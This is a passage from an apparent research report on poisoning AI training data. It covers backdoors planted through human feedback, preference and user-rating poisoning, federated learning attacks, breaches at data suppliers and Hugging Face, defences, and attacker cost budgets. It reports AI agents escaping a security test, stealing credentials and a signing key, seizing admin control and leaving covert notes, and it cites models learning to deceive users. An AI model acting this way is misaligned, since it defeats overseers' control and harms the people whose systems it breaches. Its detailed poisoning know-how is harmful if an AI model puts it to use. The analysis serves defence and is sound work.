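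Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested what a dishonest annotator could achieve. They aimed for a universal backdoor, a secret word that makes the model comply with any harmful request. Their imagined annotator adds the word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. To simulate this, they altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

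The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter version gave the higher score to the answer the original annotators had preferred.

| Poisoned comparisons | Share | Accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 212 | 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| about 1,280 | 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| about 2,130 | 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
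| 4,253 | 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score more than half the time when the word was present. A developer who tested it without the word would have seen no loss of accuracy.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. The universal backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, in both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attack covered a single topic, such as murder, or if reinforcement learning went through the data twice. Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker. They suspect this kind of training resists poisoning because it has to tolerate a lot of honest disagreement between annotators.

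In a project with 500 annotators who each judge the same number of comparisons, 25 people judge 5% of them. If three people vote on each comparison, an attacker would need about 68 annotators to control 5% of the results.

It is uncertain whether the attack requires a certain percentage of poisoned data or a certain number of poisoned examples. Two passes over data with 3% poison exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. The evidence is thin, because seeing the same prompts twice may teach a model less than seeing new ones, and they used only one dataset size. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest the opposite, but their models learned directly from poisoned answers. Nobody yet knows whether this attack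 would need 2,100 comparisons or 21,000 if a preference dataset were ten times larger.

The attack also depends on how the developer collects and uses preference data. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks for hostile labels and that the prompts from the preference data appear again during reinforcement learning. They also let the same person write the prompt and judge the answers, as Anthropic's original project did. They note in passing that giving the two jobs to different people would make the data more robust.

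Having different workers write the prompts and judge the answers could help considerably. If a share s of workers collude and the developer pairs writers and judges at random, both are attackers in only s² of cases. Controlling 250 of 100,000 comparisons would then take 25 of the 500 workers. That is more than under a three-way vote, and the developer pays for one judgement per comparison instead of three. When an honest judge gets a prompt containing the secret word, the dataset also gains a correctly judged example with that word, which would probably weaken the backdoor further.

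Filtering out harmful text wouldn't stop this attack. Developers collect this data to teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, so the attacker's prompts look much like everyone else's.

### The same poison in different models

An attacker who can edit the preferred answers may be able to do more than one who can only choose between answers. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen company or political subject. The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "What do you think?" They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

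The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model mentioned each subject after the trigger than a clean model did. It covers 6 of the 22 models tested.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
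| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |

The larger Llama 2 model was much harder to poison than the smaller one, but in the Qwen-2.5 family the average success of attacks rose from 8.0 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.3 at 14 billion. An attacker therefore can't use a model's size to predict how well poisoning will work. A contractor who doesn't know who the client is could spend months on poisoned data that works almost perfectly in one model and hardly at all in another.

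Fu and colleagues also found that the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate. Each doubling of the rate adds about the same amount to the effect, so an attacker with few accounts still has some influence.

Their second attack needs less access, because an annotator who writes prompts and judges answers could carry it out without writing any of the answers. It swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of comparisons, which made the model less truthful, honest, helpful or obedient to instructions when the trigger appeared. The researchers favoured pairs of similar overall quality, because a swapped judgement is hardest to spot in those pairs.

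### Ratings and chats from ordinary users

Some people can contribute training data without a contract, because developers also train models on feedback from their users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an ordinary user could plant false knowledge through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer, so an attacker has to get the model to produce the false claim before giving it a thumbs-up.

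The researchers used prompts that led a model to give either a true or a false answer, roughly at random, and then approved the false ones. GPT-5 followed these prompts and gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. The researchers trained a different model, Zephyr, on the ratings. Zephyr is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and they trained it with KTO, a method that learns from approvals and disapprovals of individual answers. The standard set-up had 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000.

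The results depended heavily on what the attacker wanted and how the researchers tested for it.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned ratings | Choosing it from two options | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% | no effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% | no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |

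Few people ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, as the multiple-choice test did. In open-ended answers, the false facts did not appear even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, they appeared 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model already knew how to write both secure and insecure code and only its preference had to change, whereas the false facts contradicted what it had learned.

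For the financial news, success again seemed to depend more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share. A hundred were enough for a clear effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000 honest ratings. These results come from the multiple-choice test, so they are little help in estimating how many ratings an attacker would need to change ordinary conversations.

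The attack's effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, the same attack on the invented animal had an effect of only 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. The multiple-choice effect is several times weaker than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO and KTO results comparable.

They didn't test a company's actual feedback system, which is probably harder to poison. A popular chatbot may collect far more ratings than its developer uses. If the developer trains on one rating in a hundred, an attacker needs to submit about 20,000 to get 200 into the training data. If it also uses at most five from any account, those 200 have to come from at least 40 accounts. Both limits are easy to set, and an outsider has no way of knowing them.

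Developers could also pay annotators to check what users approve. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* found that models trained to please users learned to manipulate and deceive the most susceptible of them, even without an attacker. The paper considers letting outside annotators veto user feedback, which would also make it harder for users to poison a model. But the developer would then depend on the same contractors whose identities have proved hard to check.

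Public comparison sites give volunteers more control than a rating button does. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that collects prompts and preferences in French. Visitors write any prompt they like, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They choose one of the suggested prompts less than 6% of the time. A visitor can therefore both write the prompt and judge the answers, as Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator does. The site names the models only after the vote, which makes it harder to promote a favourite model. It doesn't hinder someone who wants to poison the data, because that person cares about the text, whichever model wrote it.

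### Phones and other devices

In federated learning, a company sends its current model to a selection of contributors' phones. Each phone trains the model a little on its owner's data and returns only the resulting change, called an update. The company's server averages the updates and repeats the process. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition. The server never sees the training data, so the company can't inspect it for poison.

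An attacker can feed false data to a phone's normal training process (data poisoning). An attacker who breaks into the phone more deeply can write the model update directly (model poisoning), which does more damage but is harder to do.

For years, researchers tested such attacks on the assumption that the attacker controlled a large share of all devices, up to 25% in leading attacks. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, worked out what this would require in practice. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. At about $25 for a cheap handset, that would cost more than $6 billion.

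The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones and 100,000 phones, respectively. An attacker could rent or build a network of hijacked phones instead of buying them, but would have to hide it from security software and adapt the malicious code each time the app changed. The attacker could make money more directly by using the same access for bank fraud or ransomware. Both limits are estimates based on earlier surveys and discussions with specialists, not on a count of compromised phones.

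Shejwalkar and colleagues ran existing attacks and stronger ones of their own within these limits. They studied only attacks that lower a model's general accuracy. With no defence except plain averaging, data poisoning at 0.1% reduced accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, from 86.6% to 85.1%. Model poisoning at 0.01% reduced it from 86.6% to 82.9%. The paper gives two different figures for model poisoning on a dataset of handwritten characters, a loss of about 10 percentage points in the introduction and about 2 in the results section.

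A simple defence removed nearly all of the damage. The server sets a maximum size τ for updates and shrinks any update ∇ that exceeds it:

∇ → ∇ · τ / ‖∇‖

Capping ‖∇‖, the overall size of each phone's update, prevents any single phone from pulling the average very far. With this defence, no attack within realistic limits reduced accuracy by more than 1 percentage point. Limiting how much data each phone may contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

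The case for plain averaging is weaker than the case for this defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute plain averaging's robustness to the small number of phones the server selects, 25 to 50 per round in their experiments, which means most rounds include no compromised phone. If 0.01% of phones are compromised, a round of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one. But they also report that real systems may select up to 5,000, which raises the chance to 39%. A single compromised phone can wreck an undefended model once selected, because nothing limits the size of its update. The researchers also scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that trained well and then collapsed would still get a good score. That is fair only if the company notices the collapse and goes back to an earlier version.

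Hospitals or banks sometimes train a model together in the same way. These groups have at most about a hundred participants, all bound by contract and running professionally maintained systems. In the paper's experiments, data poisoning had no effect in this setting. The paper also argues, based on security and incentives rather than experiments, that model poisoning is impractical because the attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training.

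Later papers have answered in different ways. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that companies keep out fake devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari and Choudhary, 2024) proposes an attack that compromises only a few real devices, trains a generative model on their data and uses it to produce more. The paper presents this as cheaper and more practical than compromising every device the attack uses. Such an attack weakens the argument from cost, because the attacker can get additional realistic data without breaking into more devices.

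*BadSampler* (2024) accepts the criticism that earlier research was far from practice because it relied on unrealistic numbers of devices, and presents an attack designed to work within production limits.

*XFED* (2026) challenges the limits, arguing that malware, a flaw in a widely used app or a tampered software update could compromise a significant share of devices at once. Its attack also doesn't require those devices to communicate with each other, which removes one way they might be detected. But Shejwalkar and colleagues had already considered hijacking a popular app, and thought the difficulty was keeping control without being noticed. According to research that *XFED* cites, a successful attack usually requires about 20% of devices. That is 200 million phones for an app with a billion users, and all of them would have to stay compromised while the model trains. An app with 10,000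 users would require only 2,000, which a single piece of malware could plausibly reach.

A backdoor may still be possible with fewer compromised devices than an attack on general accuracy would need. An attack on accuracy has to outweigh the honest updates on every kind of input, while a backdoor only has to change the model's response to inputs that may never appear on honest users' phones. For example, attackers with too few devices to lower a keyboard's accuracy might be able to make it suggest a chosen word after a rare phrase.

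## Breaking into data suppliers, dataset hosts and laboratories

An intruder with write access to a stored dataset, or an employee who already has it, can add exactly 250 documents, choose their subjects and check that they are there. Threat models that give the attacker a fixed fraction of the data assume roughly this much control. Someone who posts text on the web has less, because they have to guess how much of it will reach a model.

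Where the intruder gets in matters because changes to raw crawled pages go through the curation pipeline, while changes to the finished training mix skip it. A change also has to stay in place until a developer copies the data or starts training. Stealing data requires only read access, so a report of stolen training data isn't evidence that anyone altered it.

### Data vendors and their software

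In spring 2026, hackers breached Mercor, a data broker whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) that the breach was linked to malicious code that a group called TeamPCP had hidden in LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects applications to AI services. Developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The malicious code collected login credentials and was removed within hours of its discovery.

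Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said the breach had also exposed customers' datasets. All of these claims are about copied data, and no one is known to have altered training data through the breach.

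Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. The laboratories worried that competitors might learn how they select and label data. The same information would help a poisoner among Mercor's contractors, who may not know whose model they are working on or what reviewers look for.

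Companies that run models for others also store data worth altering. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) describes a breach at one such company, Fireworks AI. The intruders used stolen internal credentials to get into Uber's account and take drivers' personal information. Notion, a software company, said the breach also exposed some of its customers' data, including AI chat transcripts. A company might later fine-tune a model on transcripts like these, but the known damage was theft. Fireworks blamed a group that steals access to AI models to use or sell.

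A compromised package would be more dangerous if it handled the training data. For example, an attacker who altered the image download tool img2dataset could make it swap the images and skip its own hash check. No such attack is known. A developer who verified the files with a separate program would still notice the swap.

### Dataset hosts

Many developers get datasets from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models and data. Users' programs log in with access tokens, which work like passwords, and users sometimes publish these tokens by mistake. In November 2023, researchers at the security firm Lasso began searching Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed tokens, and found 1,681 that still worked. SecurityWeek reports that 655 users' tokens had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' accounts. According to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace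 API token exposure*, the researchers could modify 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

Lasso's researchers therefore had the access that many poisoning papers assume an attacker has, and they got it by searching public files. Nobody knows whether someone else found the same tokens first.

In 2024, someone gained unauthorised access to Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company responded by removing tokens that belonged to whole organisations and improving its ability to find and cancel leaked ones. It also planned to replace its older read and write tokens with ones that grant narrower permissions. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a separate demonstration in which researchers impersonated a file-conversion tool on the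 site. An attacker could have used this method to replace the models of users who trusted the tool. No training data is known to have been altered through the leaked tokens, the Spaces breach or this demonstration.

People were still leaking tokens in 2026. On 10 July, an AI agent that had escaped from one of OpenAI's security tests found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agent confirmed the credentials gave write access. Over the next three days, agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems to look for answers to the tests. They took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level control in several parts of the infrastructure.

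An intruder with that much control could plausibly have altered datasets that other people use, but there is no evidence that the agents did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a later finding that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. The agents also modified a private source-code repository and proposed a change to it, but the proposal was closed before it reached any released software.

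The agents wrote to public dataset repositories, which they used to exchange commands and store stolen files. OpenAI describes this as a way of communicating and moving data, and no training examples are known to have been changed. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings have limits. For example, Hugging Face found no database writes from the machines it examined, but that doesn't prove the intruders lacked write access.

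### Inside the laboratory

OpenAI's own research systems were also vulnerable. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of an internal store that supplied software packages to research programs. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to a security test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made it unavailable. An intruder who used the store less heavily might have kept this access for longer.

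In a separate episode that began on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the store's cache with their own. Any program that requested the trusted image could have received the replacement, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. Neither episode is known to have changed training data. But an attacker could replace a dataset in a similar way if the training program requests it by name and doesn't check what it receives.

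Some employees have this kind of access as part of their jobs. Someone who maintains a training mix knows which filters it goes through and may be able to add text after the last one. They could also poison the fine-tuning data, where a backdoor may need fewer than 100 samples. The Mercor manager who reportedly hired his relatives and the project lead suspected of using a false identity both had insider access. Neither case involves known tampering with data.

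A laboratory can require a second person to approve every change to its final dataset. If it picks the approver at random from the 19 other people on a team of 20, an attacker with one accomplice on the team has about a 5% chance that the accomplice is chosen. Even an honest approver may miss a well-written poison sample because it looks harmless.

### When many datasets share a supplier

*Back to the Drawing Board* argued that controlling a large share of devices would be far too expensive, but *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* argues that it can be cheap when the devices come from the same few suppliers. The second paper studies regression models, which predict numbers and are common in industrial monitoring. Factories typically buy sensors and other connected equipment from only a few companies, so many devices have the same weaknesses. An attacker who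 can compromise one can therefore compromise others at "negligible additional cost".

If an attack on n devices costs

F + c·n

where F is the cost of finding and exploiting the weakness and c is the cost of each device, the claim is that c is close to zero. This affects how the attacker writes the poison as well as how much they can afford. An attacker with only a few poison samples has to use large false values, which are easy to spot. With many compromised sensors, the attacker can change each reading slightly and still do the same damage.

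The argument is most convincing when the devices run the same software, are reachable over a network and send readings straight into the training data. Suppose a factory has 1,000 sensors that each supply the same amount of data, and 500 come from one supplier. A flaw in that supplier's sensors could expose half the data. If the attacker can reach only 200 of them, the share falls to 20%. If technicians have already fixed half of those, it falls to 10%, which is still within the 10–30% range used in most older poisoning studies.

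But compromised sensors don't provide everything that the paper's attacker has. That attacker knows the training data and the model, and can change both the inputs and the value the model learns to predict. In a real factory, the inputs may come from sensors while a technician measures the value to be predicted, so an attacker who compromised the sensors would control only part of each example.

Tampering that affects only one supplier's devices may also be easier to find. A developer can retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn and see whether its predictions change. Small false readings that look normal individually may show up this way, though a supplier's devices can also differ for innocent reasons, such as where they are installed. The test takes little compute for a small regression model but far too much for a large language model.

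In language modelling, a shared supplier is more likely to reach many developers than to provide a large share of any one developer's data. Mercor works for several laboratories, but its experts write very little compared with the text in a pretraining dataset. That small share wouldn't protect a developer from a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of samples. Common Crawl is an exception, because it supplies nearly all the documents in Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb. An intruder there could in principle affect all three, but only if their builders downloaded the files after the intruder altered them.

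The LiteLLM attack exposed thousands of companies, but a poisoner would still have to find each company's training data, learn its format and write suitable samples. Identical sensors produce readings in the same format, so an attacker can skip most of this work for each additional sensor.

### Training data written by other models

Developers also get training data from models, which they use to rewrite web pages and generate examples for fine-tuning. Some model-written text also gets into data that developers buy as human work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes contractors who used AI to rate ChatGPT's answers even though their contracts forbade it. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people. Reviewers are told not to use AI detectors, which the guidelines describe as unreliable, and to look instead for signs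 such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. A developer may therefore not know which model wrote some of its data.

Poison doesn't pass easily from one model to another through ordinary generated text. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* found that less than 0.1% of the text from poisoned models contained the poison. At a rate just below that, a developer who generates a million examples could still collect several hundred poisoned ones, which might be enough for a simple backdoor. But the trigger would also have to appear in the generated text, and an unusual trigger rarely will unless someone puts it in the prompt.

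The 0.1% figure counts only text that visibly contains the poison, so it would miss any slight preference the poisoned model might have that shows only across thousands of answers. An assessor therefore can't use it to judge whether less visible traits can pass to a model trained on those answers.

The OpenAI incident suggests that behaviour may also spread through notes that agents leave each other during training. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving such notes in the package store, and OpenAI trained a research model while this was happening. In early July, OpenAI restricted access to the store. Within days, agents running on that model found a new way to leave notes there. The model may have learned the habit from other agents' notes, or training may have rewarded it for using the notes to solve tasks. It's impossible to tell which explanation is right without a comparison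 model that had no access to the notes during training.

A developer who uses one model to rewrite every page depends on a single supplier for the whole dataset. An attacker who changed that model or its instructions could affect every page. A developer who keeps the original pages can check for claims the model added and, if necessary, redo the rewriting with another model.

### Checks on stored data

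Tampering with stored data is easier to detect than new poison on the web, because the developer can compare the data with an earlier, trusted copy. This would flag every added document, even in a corpus too large for anyone to read, though it would also flag legitimate changes. It can't detect poison that was already in the data when the developer made the copy.

Developers can also store hashes of their files and sign them. A digital signature uses a secret key to show who approved a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who alters a signed file must also steal the secret key or get help from someone allowed to use it. OpenAI's agents stole a signing key from the package store and used it to make administrator credentials, so a developer should keep the key for signing datasets on a separate system.

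A provenance record lists where each item came from and who changed it, so a developer who discovers a compromised account can find everything that account added or changed. Access logs show who opened or changed the data, but they help only if someone acts on them. After the July break-in, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving programs as few permissions as possible, monitoring their accounts and using credentials that expire quickly. If a token expires after a day, someone who finds it in a public file a month later cannot use it.

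*AI Data Security* recommends many of these measures. The US National Security Agency published this guidance in May 2025 with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance lists ten general practices, including encryption, secure storage and regular risk assessments, and adds advice for particular risks. The table covers the measures that matter most for poisoning.

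| Measure | What the guidance asks for | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data | A signature on the original data, and one on each change by the person who made it | Changes by a corrupt signer or someone with a stolen key |
| Provenance record | A signed log to which people can add entries but not alter old ones | Poison that was there before the first entry |
| Check before training | Verification of the database's certificate, with training stopped and a full audit if it fails | Harmful changes that somebody was authorised to make |
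| Supplier certification | A formal statement that the supplier's data or model is free of known compromised data | A compromise the supplier hasn't discovered |
| Agreement between sources | For example, using an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites | Poison placed on enough websites |

The guidance says signatures should also cover the data used for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback, and that organisations should protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives. A signed log makes an insider's changes easier to trace, but it can't show whether an authorised change is harmful.

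The security guidance announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) is voluntary. Defence contractors, federal agencies, owners of national security systems and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it. The guidance is written mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, not for laboratories that pretrain on the web. It acknowledges that crawled pages have no trusted original to compare them with. It advises organisations that lack the resources to vet such data not to use it until better safeguards exist, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens has few alternatives.

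The guidance also recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison so that the model "forgets" it. Developers have little reason to rely on this, because in later experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data barely changed how many poisoned samples a backdoor needed. The guidance treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a more likely sign of an attack than a gradual one. Watching for sudden changes may help an operator notice crude tampering, but a backdoor may not affect ordinary performance.

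## What an attack costs from start to finish

Buying domains for $60 or generating 50,000 fake medical articles for $100 is only one part of an attack. A full budget also has to cover the samples that never reach the training set, and the work of planning, testing and hiding the attack. If making one poison sample costs m, placing it costs k, and the inclusion probability is p, then

cost per surviving sample = (m + k) / p

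An attacker who wants n surviving samples and has fixed costs F should expect to spend

total cost = F + n · (m + k) / p

Suppose a comment costs 5 cents to post and almost nothing to write. If each comment has a 3.9% chance of being included in the training data, an attacker spends about $1.28 for each one that is included. If the chance is ten times lower, the attacker spends about $12.80.

Papers on poisoning often use "budget" to mean something other than money. Zhang and colleagues use it for the share of the training data that is poisoned. Their usual budget of 0.1% means a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the dataset, which would cost about $3,300 to write at the price of the fake medical articles. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) is about finding the cheapest way to corrupt preference data, but it defines cost as how much the labels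 have to change. In money terms, a dishonest annotator can flip a label for free, and no amount of spending lets someone outside the project do it. The 2022 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* listed the attacker's budget as a topic for future research.

### Expired domains

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M's 408 million images costs $60 a year, or about $0.0015 per image. The price per image rises as the attacker buys more, because the attacker first buys the domains with the most images per dollar. $1,000 buys control of at least 204,000 images, at about $0.005 each.

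Most of those images have captions that don't suit a particular attack. The 1,000 suitable ones that Carlini and colleagues used in their tests would have cost up to $1 each, nearly 700 times the headline price per image.

The attacker also needs pictures to put on the domains. *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) estimates that making 400 usable poison images with commercial AI tools costs between $12.80 and $17.80, counting the fifth of generated images that are unusable. At 3 to 4.5 cents each, 1,000 pictures would cost at most $45. A different picture for each of the 41,000 images in the $60 purchase would cost over 20 times as much as the domains.

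The poisoned images will almost certainly enter the training data of a developer who downloads the images after the attacker buys the domains and doesn't check them, but no one else's. Carlini and colleagues recorded at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month, so $1,000 worth of domains would have reached about 120 downloads in a year, at roughly $8 each. The attacker can't choose who downloads the dataset.

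### Comments on web pages

Current prices for fake comments come mainly from social media. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, published by a NATO research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake comments as part of a test of how well platforms remove fake activity. In autumn 2025, they paid €121 and received 17,442 comments on their own advertisements, or about 0.7 cents each. That average is misleadingly low because sellers delivered more than three times the number ordered on Instagram. They delivered less than 1% of the order on Facebook and nothing on TikTok. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 study in which €10 bought about 200 comments, or 5 cents each.

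Blogs use different software and spam checks, so a comment on a blog may cost more or less than these prices. The table below therefore covers prices from 1 cent to $1 per comment, all for 250 surviving comments.

| Situation | Inclusion probability | Comments to post | At 1 cent | At 5 cents | At $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments stay up until the crawl | 3.9% | 6,300 | $63 | $320 | $6,300 |
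| Sites delete nine out of ten first | 0.39% | 63,000 | $630 | $3,200 | $63,000 |
| No deletions, but the developer rewrites pages and the poison is a trigger with gibberish | 0.05% | 530,000 | $5,300 | $26,000 | $530,000 |

The 3.9% was measured in one pipeline, and the last row combines it with the 1.2% of gibberish samples that survived rewriting. The deletion rate in the middle row is a guess. A loose comparison comes from social media, where Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that 43% of the fake activity they had bought on X, and all they had bought on Bluesky, was still online after four weeks.

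If a backdoor depends on the total amount of poisoned text instead of the number of documents, the attacker has to post about 34 times as many comments. The lowest total cost then rises from $63 to about $2,100.

Accounts can cost more than the comments. Platforms usually send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the price of this access daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge, the average price over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. List prices don't include the cost of failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked only 21% of the time and another's worked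 over 90% of the time. Assuming the average American price, an attacker who had to pay for each failure would spend about $1.24 per working account with the worse vendor.

If each account posts ten comments, 6,300 comments need 630 accounts, which cost about $160 at $0.26 each. Some sites trust only accounts with a history, which cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, at a median price of $157. At that price, 630 accounts would cost about $99,000. The attacker could probably pay less by choosing old accounts with few followers, since buyers on these marketplaces often want both age and followers.

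### Paid contributors

An attacker hired to write fine-tuning data pays nothing to place it and earns wages. If 250 answers take two hours each at $45 an hour, the attacker earns $22,500. The downside is the risk of getting caught.

In the earlier example, reviewers have a 5% chance of catching each poisoned answer, and the company deletes all the work of anyone it dismisses. The attacker then needs about 35 accounts that submit 20 answers each, which takes 1,400 hours of work. An honest worker would earn $63,000 in that time. If the company also withholds pay from the accounts it catches, the attacker keeps about $22,500, or $16 an hour. The attack then costs about $40,000 in lost wages, plus the price of 35 identities.

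An attack that needed fewer samples would cost less. A backdoor that needs 90 answers, the upper end of what Souly and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, would cost about $15,000 in lost wages and require 13 accounts. Weaker review would reduce the number of accounts needed. If each answer had a 1% chance of discovery, seven accounts could supply 250 surviving answers.

The price of those identities is the biggest unknown. A phone verification costs a few cents, but it doesn't get anyone through a video interview and a background check. Being caught could also lead to prosecution, which would matter far more to a lone contractor than to someone working for a foreign government.

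### The three budgets compared

The table leaves out fixed costs.

| | Expired domains | Web comments | Paid contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1,000 images with suitable captions | 250 pages with a planted comment | 250 fine-tuning answers |
| Direct cost | About $1,000 for the first year | $63 to $63,000 without rewriting | About $40,000 in lost wages plus identities, or a $22,500 income if nobody checks |
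| Measured | Domain prices, images per domain, downloads | Survival in one pipeline, prices on social media | Advertised pay |
| Guessed | Whether the intended victim will download the images unchecked | Price of a blog comment, deletions, survival in other pipelines | Quality of review, price of an identity, legal risk |
| What matters most | Who downloads the images, and when | Inclusion probability | Chance and consequences of getting caught |

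The estimate for domains is the most reliable because Carlini and colleagues looked up the actual prices, but it is the least relevant to a developer who trains on text that someone else has already collected. For comments, the plausible price and the plausible probability of inclusion each vary about a hundredfold, so an assessor can estimate the cost to an order of magnitude at best. More accurate comment prices wouldn't help much while nobody knows how many comments a private pipeline keeps.

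### Expertise, trial runs and waiting

The fixed costs of a cheap comment campaign could easily exceed the cost of posting. At the $45 an hour offered to copywriters, a month of full-time planning and writing costs about $7,200, and someone who understands curation pipelines would probably charge more.

A careful attacker would also want to test the poison by training models on it. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four computing nodes to train each 1.3-billion-parameter model. If each node has eight chips and a chip rents for $3 an hour, one run costs about $860, so a clean model and four poisoned ones would cost about $4,300. With the month of work included, the fixed costs come to about $11,500, or $46 for each of 250 surviving samples. Posting adds only 25 cents per surviving sample in the cheapest case. Later campaigns would cost less because the attacker could reuse much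 of this work.

Trial models are a poor guide to how well an attack will work on the real target. The smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained would be the cheapest to copy, but at the highest poisoning rate, poisoning had nearly three times as much effect on it after fine-tuning as on the largest one. Commercial models are far larger than either.

An attacker can wait years for results. The Olmo 3 models, released in 2025, used Wikipedia text from March 2023. Someone who spends $1,000 a year on domains pays about $3,000 over three years. The delay is a bigger problem for an attacker with a deadline, because a claim planted to affect an election can't do so if the model comes out afterwards.

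The attacker also learns very little from a failed attack. If the trigger has no effect on the finished model, the developer may have used an older crawl, filtered out the poison or trained the behaviour away. The result looks the same in each case, so the attacker doesn't know which part of the plan to change.

### When one change removes every sample

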